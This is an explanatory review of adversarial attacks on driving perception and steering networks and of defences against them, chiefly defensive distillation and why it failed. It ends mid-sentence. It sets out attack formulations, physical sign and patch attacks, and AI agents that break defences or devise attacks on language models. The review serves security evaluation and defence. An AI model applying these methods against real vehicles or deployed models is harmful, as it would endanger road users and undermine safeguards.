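# Defences beyond adversarial training for learned driving and perception systems: distillation, intrusion detection and formal verification

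## How learned driving systems are attacked and how a defence is judged

A learned driving system uses neural networks to turn sensor data into a description of the road, or directly into steering commands. These networks are accurate on ordinary images but can fail on images that someone has deliberately altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the network's training data. Other defences include distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another; monitors, which raise an alarm when camera data or messages between the vehicle's computers look wrong; and formal verification, which computes a guarantee that holds for a whole set of inputs. Judging any of these defences requires considering what an attacker can access, what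 the attacker knows, and how hard people have tried to break the defence.

### Two designs for a driving system

The standard design is a modular pipeline. Perception networks first convert camera images, radar echoes and point clouds from LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of objects with labels and positions. Prediction then estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control translates the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each module relies on the output of the one before it. If perception misses a pedestrian, planning can therefore pick a bad path that leads to a collision.

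The other design is an end-to-end network, which learns the whole task at once. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, describes one as a map from a sequence of sensor inputs to a sequence of control outputs. The simplest networks map a single camera frame to a steering angle. Some recent ones build on vision-language models, which process images and text together and can explain a manoeuvre in words.

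An attack's success rate has to be read differently for a pipeline and an end-to-end network. In a pipeline, a wrong label endangers the car only if the error persists through tracking, planning and control, and often it does not. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time had no effect on the full system. An end-to-end network has fewer stages that can stop an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches against end-to-end planners on a driving benchmark, and for one planner the rate of unsafe time-to-collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The increase is serious, but the rate is still far below the near-total success that attacks on isolated classifiers often reach.

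### What counts as an adversarial example

For a classifier f and an image x whose correct class is y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network outputs any wrong class, from targeted ones, which require a particular wrong class. The most common measure of size is the maximum norm, under which no single pixel may change by more than ε. A usual test value is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. A sticker on a stop sign exceeds that limit because it changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so evidence that a network withstands small changes across the whole image doesn't show that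 it can withstand a sticker.

A steering network F outputs a number, and almost any change δ to the input image x moves that number a little. The natural definition therefore counts an attack as successful only when it moves the output by more than a threshold τ, that is, when |F(x + δ) − F(x)| > τ. Results then depend on τ, so studies that use different thresholds are hard to compare.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) tests attacks on steering prediction in two forms, using camera images from a public steering challenge. The first form is classification, with a threshold on the angle separating "left", "straight" and "right". With no limit on the change to the image, the attack always produced the chosen class, and for one of the two networks a very small change was enough. The second form predicts the angle as a number, and the attack tries to increase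 the squared error. The error grew by a factor of 2.4 for the median image, more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and 69 for the worst. The factor of 69 is relative to an error that was tiny to begin with. In the example the paper illustrates, the predicted angle went from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The error ratio does not measure whether a two-degree change matters, which depends on the speed, the road and how many frames in a row the attacker can corrupt.

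### Where an attacker can act, and what the attacker knows

Many attacks start outside the car. Khan and colleagues sort them into patches (stickers, posters, altered textures), physical objects, and signals aimed at the sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews cases of each: 3D-printed shapes that LiDAR software labelled as vehicles, reflective patches that cause sign errors at night, and lighting effects that people cannot perceive. *AD²* includes sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to the picture. If a driving system processes written language, words alone may be enough to mislead it. In an experiment reported by The Decoder, a driving system shown misleading text on signs ignored pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. An attacker may also want to control a vehicle rather than crash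 it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a screen on the back of one vehicle to lead the vehicle behind it along a chosen route, in simulation and with a small model car indoors.

Other attacks start inside the car. Its electronic control units, the small computers that run the engine, brakes and sensors, exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in way to authenticate a sender. Chernikova and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over one control unit and uses it to send altered images that appear to come from the camera. This attacker can set every pixel exactly, which is impossible with a printed sign, so the small-change definition fits this case best. The attacker could also send false steering or brake commands, but Chernikova and colleagues argue that a slightly altered image is less likely to alert a human or anomaly-detection software.

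Attackers also differ in what they know about the target network. A white-box attacker has its weights and design, a black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance when the design is public but the weights are not. An attacker without access to the target can still build an attack on a different network and use it unchanged. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because networks with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that patches made for one of three vision-language driving models kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others. They worked entirely in a simulator. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed also used simulation or recorded data, and those on LiDAR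 and radar mostly assume white-box access.

### Attacks on production vehicles

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on real cars since at least 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes its attack as the first physical one to succeed against a commercial sign classifier. Fortune (2020) reported that the security company McAfee had misled Teslas with an altered sign. The attack required a particular sequence of events with a driver-assist function, and it did not work on the supplier Mobileye's latest camera at the time. Each result concerned one product, so neither could show how common the weakness was.

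Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They made the patches with the three published methods that had already shown transfer in the physical world, using two different stand-in networks for each method. They tested 30 combinations of sign, method, stand-in network and car, with three runs of each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both on the stop-sign function of a single car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

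Wang and colleagues suggest that a major reason for the gap is a design they call spatial memorisation. Three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for as little as a second, remembered it for at least a minute after the testers took it away, and cleared it only on passing the spot. Suppose, as a simplification, that an attack succeeds independently with probability p at each of n moments when the car could detect the sign. Hiding a sign then requires success every time, which has probability pⁿ, while making a false sign appear requires only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding works about 35% of the time and appearing practically always. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, the success rates of some fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

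Memory cannot fully explain the results, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that failed has memory for stop signs. Something about the recognition networks themselves, or the way manufacturers tune them, must also matter, but outsiders cannot inspect either. The test was also limited to cars driving at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, and the estimate that its results apply to a third of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 counts all sales of the brands involved, not just the models tested.

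The newer *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the easier attack, making a car detect a sign that does not exist. The team printed patterns that resemble street art or advertising and that most people in a user study did not take for signs. Two production cars from leading brands displayed them as real signs in 97% of drives, one as a 5 km/h limit and the other as a children-crossing warning. The team moved each car away between runs so that a sign stored from an earlier run could not inflate the score. The evidence that a false sign can make a car brake comes from a simulation, in which the vehicle stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker without inside knowledge would find it hard to hide a sign from a current production car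 and considerably easier to make the car detect a false one, although two cars are a small sample.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner part looks for the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Yan and Yin count it among the two most promising defences they review. It has costs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by running an attack on every batch of training images, which multiplies the computing time. Accuracy on clean images often drops, a real price in a vehicle that meets clean images nearly all the time. And the protection extends mainly to the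 kind and size of change used in training: a network hardened against faint noise may still fail on a sticker, or on noise a little stronger than ε.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

A defence that stops last year's attacks on a sign classifier may still fail, because a real attacker who learns of the defence will change the method. The informative test is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Many evaluations still don't include one. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested its defence on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with patches on it, and the defence raised correct readings from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16. The patches came from other networks, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work. The result shows an improvement against an attacker who does not know about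 the defence, but it is not yet known how much of that improvement would remain against one who does.

Gradient masking is the most common reason a weak test gives misleading results. Most white-box attacks compute a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and then change the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Some defences make the gradient zero or useless by rounding off the input, adding randomness or flattening the output. The attack then fails, and the measured accuracy under attack is high. But the network still gets images close to the original wrong, and an attacker can find them by transferring an attack from an undefended network, by trial and error without gradients, or by rewriting the defence to restore a usable gradient. One warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, which means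 the white-box attack was poor, since it had more information about the network.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They name gradient masking and related effects as the most common cause of wrong robustness claims. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a decade of work has brought slow progress even on small perturbations, the simplest version of the problem.

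### When AI agents do the attacking

AutoAdvExBench measures whether an AI agent can carry out adaptive attacks. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting a defence as broken when its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that teachers of the subject had rewritten as tidy exercises.

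In the first version of the benchmark, from early 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the conference version, published that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, respectively. These are the latest scores available, but they are old for this field. The public results page, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

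On real code, the best early agent got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and finished with 11 broken. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library. The low score therefore reflected messy code as much as robust networks, and agents have since become much better at handling messy code, so the 37% is best taken as a lower limit on what an agent could do today. But the result may also overstate the threat to vehicles, because some of the defences had published breaks that the models may have seen in training, some implementations may be weaker than their inventors intended, and all of the defences protect image classifiers. Agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that devised attacks on language models stronger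 than all of the more than 30 existing methods it tested.

The absence of a known attack is evidence for a defence only to the extent that capable people have tried to break it. Often few had, because breaking one more defence takes an expert's time and, as Carlini and colleagues observe, the academic community does not usually treat it as a research contribution. In their first experiments, however, an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price a developer has little excuse for not making the attempt, and an outsider with the code can make it too. A defence that has survived a long, well-funded search by strong agents with full access deserves more trust than one that survived a few standard attacks in 2019, and one that nobody has tried to break deserves very little. Even a long search covers only the attacks that people or agents had thought of by then, and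 new ones may be found while a car sold today is still in use, which may be for fifteen years.

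## Defensive distillation: how it works and why it failed

Defensive distillation is a training procedure meant to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), using driverless cars as one example of what could go wrong. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5%. Within a year, two researchers at Berkeley made small changes to the same attack and raised the rate above 96%. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to explain why the original tests, which looked convincing, were misleading.

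### The procedure

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced ordinary distillation as a way to shrink networks. A large network, the teacher, labels the training data, and a smaller one, the student, learns from those labels and ends up about as accurate while needing far less computing power. Papernot and colleagues kept the labelling step but gave the student the same design as the teacher, since they were after resilience and not compression. (Work on defences and distillation now also covers an unrelated problem: Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, study how a company can stop outsiders from training a copy of its model on the model's outputs.)

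The procedure relies on a setting called temperature. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T),

where z_i is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Networks normally use T = 1. For two classes with logits 5 and 0, that gives probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. At T = 5 they soften to 0.73 and 0.27, and at T = 100 they are almost equal. The order of the classes never changes, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest.

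Defensive distillation then takes four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the usual labels, which give the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record all its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train the student on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
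4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and put it into use.

Defensive distillation requires a second training run, but it doesn't require generating adversarial examples, and the finished network is as fast as before. But the method needs a softmax, which a network that outputs a steering angle as a plain number doesn't have.

### Why its inventors expected it to work

Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons, the first of which concerns the soft labels. Suppose someone writes a 7 so badly that it looks like a 1. An ordinary label gives 7 a probability of 1, and training pushes the network towards complete confidence. A teacher might give 7 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4, so the soft label includes information about how the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to stop the student from fitting individual training images too tightly,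 so that its output would change more gradually around them.

The second reason concerns the gradients that attackers use. Differentiating the softmax with respect to pixel x_j gives

∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_k p_k (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_k/∂x_j).

If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes all these gradients smaller. The student, however, runs at temperature 1 rather than T. Papernot and colleagues argued that the low sensitivity would persist because it is stored in the weights, which do not change when the temperature is lowered. They presented this as an intuition that needed formal analysis.

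They also noted that the student's training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so perfect training would reproduce the teacher. Any gain in robustness therefore has to come from imperfect training, which is awkward for the theory.

### The 2015 results

The tests used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars and trucks). The attack, which members of the team had published earlier, uses gradients to find the few pixels that matter most, then changes them drastically to try to make the network output a particular wrong class. It stops after changing 112 input values. For each network, the team tried to push each of 100 images into each of the nine wrong classes, a total of 900 attempts.

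| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so the protection seemed to cost almost nothing.

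Distillation shrank gradients even more than it reduced attack success. Papernot and colleagues computed the average gradient size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother, but they had run the computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵. Gradients that small therefore reflect the limits of the number format more than how the classifier responds to a changed pixel.

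They also estimated robustness directly, as the average share of the input that an attacker has to change. On MNIST this rose from 1.55% to 13.79%. The estimate depends on the attack used, and a better attack may need a smaller change. The 13.79% figure is also close to 14.3%, the share of an MNIST image that 112 pixels make up, so it may mostly reflect attempts that reached the 112-pixel limit.

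The row for T = 1 shows that soft labels without a raised temperature barely helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR10 the attack did slightly better than against the undefended network. This suggests that most of the defence's effect came from temperature and little from the soft labels, but doesn't prove it, because a confident teacher at T = 1 produces soft labels that are nearly the same as ordinary ones and so carry little extra information.

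Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still succeed and left those tests to future work. They were more confident about attackers who adapt to the defence, arguing that existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network, so it was unclear how knowing about the defence would help an attacker.

### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found the explanation in the size of the logits. Training pushes the student's probabilities towards its labels, and these probabilities are computed from the logits divided by T. A student trained at T = 100 therefore needs logits about 100 times larger to become as confident as an ordinary network. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean logit size (the sum of the absolute values for one image) of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in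 a distilled one. The large logits do no harm during training, because dividing by 100 brings them back to a normal range. The developer then sets the temperature to 1, so the softmax exponentiates logits in the hundreds without first scaling them down.

Suppose a distilled network computes a logit of 500 for the correct class and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻⁵⁰⁰), and the rate at which p changes with its logit is p(1 − p). Since 1 − p is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, that rate is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a value that small, so the computer stores zero. The same happens whenever the gap between the two logits exceeds about 104. The gradient for every pixel contains this factor, so all the gradients are zero, and an attack that ranks pixels by gradient cannot rank them.

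Now divide the logits by 100, which makes them 5 and 0. The probability p becomes 0.9933, and p(1 − p) is about 0.0066, which any attack can use. (Measured against the original logits, the rate is smaller by another factor of 100, but that affects all pixels equally and leaves their ranking alone.)

Dividing the logits by 100 never changes which one is largest, so the student assigns every possible image to the same class at temperature 1 as at temperature 100. Step 4 of the procedure therefore cannot remove any adversarial examples. A gap of 500 in the student is also no harder to close than a gap of 5 in an ordinary network. The student's logits are about 100 times larger, but they also move about 100 times as far when a pixel changes, so roughly the same change to the image reverses their order.

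The argument from the gradient formula fails for the same reason. The formula gives smaller gradients at high T only if the logits stay fixed, but training at T multiplies them by about T, which cancels the factor 1/T. Once the temperature returns to 1, the output is almost perfectly flat around most images, a clear case of gradient masking. Near the boundary between two classes, where p is close to one half, it is about T times steeper than in an ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues had measured the flat regions and concluded that the network was smooth.

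### The corrected attack

In their 2015 evaluation of distillation, Papernot and colleagues used a variant of the attack that takes its gradients after the softmax, where they vanish, as Carlini and Wagner learned from them directly. The attack as first published avoids this problem by taking its gradients from the logits, before the softmax, but it also fails on distilled networks because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can overturn the decision, yet the attack gives both changes the same weight. It may therefore pass over a useful pixel because that pixel also affects a class with no chance of being chosen. The attack succeeds on ordinary networks despite this flaw, but the flaw is enough to stop it on a network whose logits are a hundred times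 larger.

Carlini and Wagner fixed both problems. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and took the gradient of the result, which restores the usable numbers in the example above. They also simplified the score used to rank pixels and searched over single pixels instead of pairs, which made the search much faster. Papernot and colleagues' attack had succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on MNIST at T = 100. The corrected attack made the network output the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, less than 5% of the image.

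Against an undefended network, the corrected attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner point out that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so this result doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker. A rough but fairer comparison uses the more successful attack on each network. The success rates are then 95.89% for the undefended network in the 2015 tests and 96.4% for the distilled one, which shows no sign of a benefit from distillation.

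They advised designers of defences to find out why an attack fails before taking the failure as evidence that the defence works. Here the attack failed for a superficial reason, which a developer would have seen by looking at the logits or printing a few gradients.

Days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at T = 100. They used all 10,000 test images, far more than in 2015, but the attack was again a standard one that nobody had adapted to the defence.

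### Stronger attacks

A longer study soon followed, and it appeared at a security conference in 2017. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built new attacks that don't depend on repairing an old one. To push an image x into a target class t, they look for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

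The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest of the others, and the constant c balances the two terms. The number κ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others, so a large κ produces images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Because f subtracts one logit from another without using the softmax, its gradient cannot round to zero as the earlier ones did. The choice of f matters a good deal even on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the standard training loss, which earlier work had most often suggested, did worst.

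They made three versions, one for each way of measuring the change to an image: the number of pixels altered, the straight-line distance from the original, and the largest change to any one pixel. All three succeeded on every image tested, against distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR10 at T = 100.

Distillation did force attacks to change images slightly more. For a randomly chosen target class, the average number of altered pixels rose from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR10. The largest relative increase was in straight-line distance on CIFAR10, which nearly doubled from 0.33 to 0.60. Spread over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image, a distance of 0.60 is still a typical change of less than 3 steps on a brightness scale of 255, which few people would notice.

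The most direct evidence against the original claim comes from varying the temperature, T. With the 2015 attack, success fell quickly as T rose from 1 to 100, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example it found had no relation to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05. Raising T therefore made the older attack fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

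Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second time with a transfer attack, using images altered to fool an undefended network. With κ at 40, all of the images also fooled the distilled network. Between two undefended networks, each trained on half of the data, a κ of about 20 had been enough for nearly all to transfer. Distillation therefore again had some effect, but an attacker can overcome it by raising κ so that the undefended network misclassifies the images more confidently.

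Dividing the logits by T made some older attacks work on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner say they don't know why. Vanishing gradients therefore don't fully explain the results in Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 follow-up. The failure is little reassurance to a defender, though, because the method trades accuracy for speed. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it reached a randomly chosen target on only 42% of MNIST images even when the network had no defence.

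The case for distillation assumes that adversarial examples sit in blind spots that a network develops by overfitting its training data. A rival explanation is that networks behave almost linearly around each image, so many small changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the output. If that is right, a network that overfits less would have much the same weakness, and soft labels might do little for robustness.

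### What the extended version conceded

A year later, two of the method's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), revised it in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They accept that attackers can evade the original by transferring examples from an undefended network or by using optimisation attacks like those of Carlini and Wagner. They attribute its failure against optimisation attacks to gradient masking.

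The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the source of the oversized logits. It still trains two networks in sequence, but what passes from the first to the second is a measure of uncertainty. The developer runs the first network on each training image about 20 times, switching off a random selection of its neurons each time, and computes how much the logits vary. Call this variation σ(x), and call its largest value over the training set σ_max. The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for inputs that look wrong, and its label for image x is

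- 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max for the correct class,
- α · σ(x)/σ_max for the outlier class,
- 0 for every other class.

Papernot and McDaniel used α = 0.9, so the image on which the first network was least certain gets a label that assigns 90% probability to the outlier class. Setting α to 1 or more made the network reject too many normal images. They also added a penalty during training, meant to deal with very small changes to the input.

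The defence now succeeds if it either classifies an altered image correctly or puts it in the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel tried three attacks on MNIST, including one based on Carlini and Wagner's. Without the defence, these made the network misclassify between 90.8% and 96% of the altered images. The defence succeeded on a large fraction of the images from the two older attacks, as long as their straight-line distance from the originals stayed below 4. Above about 5, the changes begin to turn one digit into another even for a human reader. The attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still worked over a certain range of its confidence setting, which Papernot and McDaniel describe as a remaining window for evasion.

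They also looked for gradient masking, which the 2015 tests had not done. They transferred adversarial examples from undefended networks and from other networks with the same defence, and found error rates similar to those of white-box attacks, so the usual sign of masking was absent. This improves on the earlier method and makes it less likely that the new version fails in the same way as the old one.

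Performance on clean images suffered more than before. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, which means about 70% more errors, and the network put just under 1% of normal images in the outlier class. With a camera that delivers 30 images a second, a rate near 1% would mean rejecting a normal image every few seconds. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only handwritten digits. It supports the view that a network can reject some adversarial examples with a moderate loss of performance on clean images, but it is much weaker evidence about road scenes, where unfamiliar but harmless images are far more common.

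### Later tests in other fields

Reviews still list defensive distillation, usually with a warning. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a notable approach but adds that later research found critical weaknesses. Researchers continue to test it, partly because it adds no delay when the network is running.

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, tested defensive distillation on software that manages mobile phone networks. Their targets included a classifier that detects radio interference and a program that decides when to switch off cells to save power. Their black-box attacker observes the inputs and the resulting decisions, trains a copy on them, and uses the copy to design changes to the inputs. To overcome distillation on the interference classifier, the attacker had to increase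 the average size of the change by only 0.05 on the study's scale, compared with 0.16 to overcome adversarial training. On the power-saving program, adversarial training again gave better protection overall, although distillation did better against small changes.

Gajjar and colleagues believe that distillation did so badly because the copy was so accurate, though they didn't test this separately. The way temperature works supports their explanation. Temperature never changes which class wins, so it has no effect that an attacker who sees only final decisions could observe. A copy trained on those decisions in the ordinary way has logits of ordinary size and usable gradients. The comparison with adversarial training needs some caution because, for the power-saving program, the team generated the training examples with the same stand-in network that the attacker used. This probably makes adversarial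 training look better than it would against an attacker with a different network.

Researchers have also applied distillation to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which action to take. Some driving controllers learn this way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that distillation reduces sensitivity to small changes but is less effective against strong attacks. They also cite findings that highly adaptive attackers can get around it, and recommend combining it with adversarial training or attack detection.

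One newer method in their survey, tested on simple video games, does not rely on temperature and instead trains the student with two explicit goals. The first is a wide gap between the probability of the teacher's chosen action and the probabilities of all the others. The second is a small gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The second goal addresses sensitivity more directly than the 2015 procedure did, but the old problem could return because a network can meet both goals by becoming extremely confident. A saturated softmax has a wide gap and almost no gradient. To rule this out, a tester would have to attack the logits directly and transfer adversarial examples from an undefended network, as in the tests that exposed the original method's weakness.

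## Distillation and other defences tested on steering and traffic-sign networks

The tests that first supported defensive distillation, and those that refuted it in 2016, used small pictures of digits and objects. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran an early direct comparison on steering networks. They tried five attacks on three networks and tested four defences: adversarial training, distillation, feature squeezing (which compares the network's outputs for an image and a simplified copy of it) and monitoring of the graphics processor's load. No defence stopped all five attacks. Distillation weakened only the two attacks that are hardest to use in a moving car.

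### Three steering networks and five attacks

Each network takes a single camera frame and outputs a steering angle. Epoch had done well in a public steering contest run by the online school Udacity, and DAVE-2 is a small network from Nvidia. The third, VGG16, is an image classifier that the team converted by replacing its last layer. The team trained all three on 33,805 road images from Udacity and tested them on another 5,614. Their typical error (the root mean square) was between 0.09 and 0.11, with steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1. A network that always steered straight ahead would have had an error of 0.21.

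An attack counted as successful if it changed the predicted steering angle by more than 0.3, which is about three times the networks' normal error and more than the typical steering angle in the test images. But the team measured these changes one frame at a time and did not test the attacks on a moving vehicle, even in simulation.

Two of the attacks compute a new change for every frame, one by taking five small steps along the gradient and the other by running an optimiser for up to 100 steps. A third uses a separate network trained beforehand to generate a change for each frame in one pass. The last two are universal attacks, which add the same precomputed change to every frame.

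| Attack | Success, Epoch | Success, DAVE-2 | Success, VGG16 | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% | 42–62 ms |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 105–244 ms |
| Generated for each frame | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 5–6 ms |
| Universal, optimised | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | none measurable |
| Universal, generated | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% | none measurable |

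The attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image. The generated changes could alter a pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 76 steps out of 255, while the usual test limit is 8 steps. Their near-perfect success is therefore partly due to the larger limit.

When Deng and colleagues used changes built on one network to attack another, the average success rate dropped to about 4%. They conclude that manufacturers should keep the details of their networks secret. That is sensible, but the 4% is weak evidence that secrecy protects a car, because the attacks were not built to transfer, the three designs differ a good deal, and one pairing still reached 30%. Fernandez and colleagues later found that patches kept most of their effect when moved between vision-language driving models.

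### Distillation without class probabilities

A steering network has no class probabilities to pass on, so Deng and colleagues had the student copy the teacher in two other places. If f(x_i) and g(x_i) are the angles that teacher and student predict for frame x_i, and z_i and z′_i are the outputs of their last hidden layers, the loss over n frames is

L = (1/n) Σ_i ( λ ‖z_i − z′_i‖ + ‖f(x_i) − g(x_i)‖ ).

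The number λ sets how much the hidden layer counts, and the team tried seven values between 0.01 and 10. The hidden layer is useful because it contains more information than the steering angle. A straight country road and a junction that the car should drive straight through both call for an angle near zero, but they produce different hidden outputs. The student learns from this extra information, much as a classifier learns from soft labels.

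λ is only a weight, although the paper calls it a temperature. Nothing divides the network's outputs during training, so the oversized logits that made the original method fail can't arise in the same way. An older problem remains, because the loss measures only how well the student matches the teacher on clean frames and has no term for changing the student's behaviour on altered ones.

With λ at 0.1, distillation cut the success of the gradient-step attack on Epoch from about 60% to near 10%. It also weakened the per-frame optimisation attack, but did little against the generated and universal changes. Deng and colleagues argue that distillation smooths the network's gradients, which hinders attacks that follow them, while the generators learn to disturb features the network needs. The generated changes resembled lane markings when amplified.

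The drop to 10% could mean that the distilled network reacts less to small changes. It could also mean that its gradients now guide the attack less well, so five steps no longer achieve much. Running a longer attack under the same limit, or testing changes transferred from the undistilled network, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study reports neither for the distilled networks.

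Distillation looks better here than adversarial training, but the team tested only a weaker form of adversarial training. That form at best cut the gradient-step attack's success rate on Epoch to 39.3%, and it left the other four attacks at roughly 90% or more on every network. The team retrained each network on a fixed set of adversarial examples from one attack at a time, whereas the stronger form searches for new worst-case changes throughout training, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation is the better defence.

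### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that leaves the network unchanged. It simplifies the image and checks whether the network's answer changes much. One simplification rounds colours to fewer levels, which erases small changes spread over many pixels. Another, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and s_1(x), s_2(x) and so on are the simplified copies, the score is

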